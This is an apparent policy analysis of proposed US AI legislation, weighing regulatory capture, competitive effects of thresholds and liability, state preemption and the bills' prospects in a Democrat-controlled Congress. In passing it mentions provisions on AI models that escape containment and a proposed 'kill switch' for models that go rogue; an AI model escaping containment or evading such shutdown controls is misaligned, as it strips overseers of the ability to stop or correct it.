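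The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI limit the growth of companies' model capabilities or the resources they use to develop their models. A limit on growth rates would protect whoever is ahead. If the leader scores 100 on some measure, a follower scores 80, and both improve by the maximum of 10 per cent a quarter, they will score about 146 and 117 after a year, and the gap will have grown from 20 points to 29. A ceiling on the level that any lab may reach would instead help followers, who could catch up while the leader stood still. Since either limit would favour some labs over others, CAISI should have to publish its reasons for choosing one.

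### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. The usual objection is that leading labs write rules that they can meet and smaller rivals can't.

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. For example, a testing law might cost every lab $50m a year and lead a small lab with $500m in annual sales to leave the market. If 40 per cent of those sales moved to the largest lab, it would gain $200m in sales. At a 50 per cent profit margin, that would add $100m in profit, twice what the law costs it.

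A law can protect the company that lobbied for it from competitors even if nobody intends this, and the lobbyist may sincerely believe in the law. So the useful evidence is whom the rules would burden. The risk assessments and outside tests in Amodei's plan would favor Anthropic, which already does both, while a new rival would have to start from nothing. But the wait and the power to block training would restrict the strongest labs first, and with a model as strong as Mythos 5, Anthropic would be among the first to wait. The plan would also give new powers to a government that had recently taken Anthropic's products off the market, so protection from competitors seems an unlikely motive.

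The FRONTIER Act puts its largest costs on about five companies. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised it for concentrating on the "handful of companies pushing the frontier" and leaving everyone else alone. Some of its details favour small labs. Because the second tier requires both revenue and spending, a lab that had spent $5bn but sold nothing would have only the basic reporting duties. The regulator may raise the thresholds but not lower them, which protects start-ups but would also prevent it from extending the rules to a small lab that learned to build dangerous models cheaply.

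The bill could unintentionally cover small companies because it counts the computing power used for a model's original training together with that used for any later changes. A start-up that lightly modified someone else's very large open-weight model might then count as a frontier developer. Legislators could prevent this by excluding developers who contributed only a small fraction of the total computing power.

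SAFE AI's liability rule is more likely to raise rivals' costs. It would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A lab with billions in revenue could pay a claim that would bankrupt a small lab. An open-weight developer would be even worse off, because it can't monitor or correct a model that runs on other people's computers. That may be fair, since the developer chose to take that risk. But compulsory insurance, priced by the danger of the model, would let a careful small lab compete on better terms than if each lab had to cover claims with its own money.

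Many safety advocates also accused Anthropic of serving itself, but they objected that its October draft was too weak. It would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the labs, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, yet the draft would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that a law displacing state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

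Such a law would protect Anthropic from the government. It would not raise rivals' costs much, because almost any lab could comply cheaply. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a government that can't enforce rules on labs in general. That fear is understandable given what happened in June, but it led to a draft that would have made officials nearly powerless against every lab.

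In a statement reported by New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic answered that the draft requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim is very critical of the draft but considers its provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than FRONTIER's.

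Sacks and the safety advocates can both be partly right because they criticised different documents. The October draft would have constrained Anthropic very little, while the November plan would constrain it a good deal. Readers should judge a lab's proposal by its clauses rather than by the lab's reputation.

Lawmakers need the labs' knowledge, so they can't keep the labs out of the drafting, but they can make it easier for others to object. The FRONTIER Act would have its regulator write rules under the ordinary federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes public comments before adopting it. A start-up could read a proposed threshold and explain why it was unfair, which it can't do with the administration's unpublished framework. Setting the standard in the statute, as Anthropic proposes, would prevent labs from lobbying the agency to change it, but Congress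 would have to correct every mistake itself.

Schiff gives the best reason for making rules compulsory even when the largest labs ask for them. In September he welcomed the companies' interest in independent monitors and argued that the law should require them of every company (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Under a voluntary scheme, a lab that accepts monitors bears costs its rivals can avoid. A lab that asks Congress to impose those costs on everyone is protecting its own interests, but also asking for competitive neutrality.

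### Prospects in the next Congress

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

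Those majorities may not be enough to enact a law, because most Senate bills need 60 votes and Trump could veto anything that passes. SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Incoming Democratic committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdictions.

Republicans have shown some interest. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, supports a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators discussed a draft in September that would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws. By October, a reported bill from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy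 Klobuchar was still far from a deal.

The proposals differ in how they treat state laws, which affects competition. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft that became FRONTIER the best federal framework so far, but harmful as written because it would override so much state law. All three bills now leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will gain full control of six more states in January, so a lab may soon have to satisfy several sets of rules, and the paperwork will burden the smallest labs most. A federal law could limit that burden without weakening any state's standards by requiring every state to accept the same test results and forms.

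A law's start date can also give some labs a head start. If an approval duty began on January 1, a lab that released a model on December 31 could sell it without review. A rival that finished a comparable model five days later would launch 35 days behind if review took 30 days. Congress could remove most of the incentive to rush by requiring labs to submit already-released models for the same test within a few weeks of the start date.

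SAFE AI has the longest gap between the power to halt a model and a standard for judging it. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment. Until then, officials could halt a model before any federal standard defined a safe one, as they did with Fable 5 in June. Even a crude interim test would be better than none, if the regulator published it within 60 days and applied it to every covered lab.
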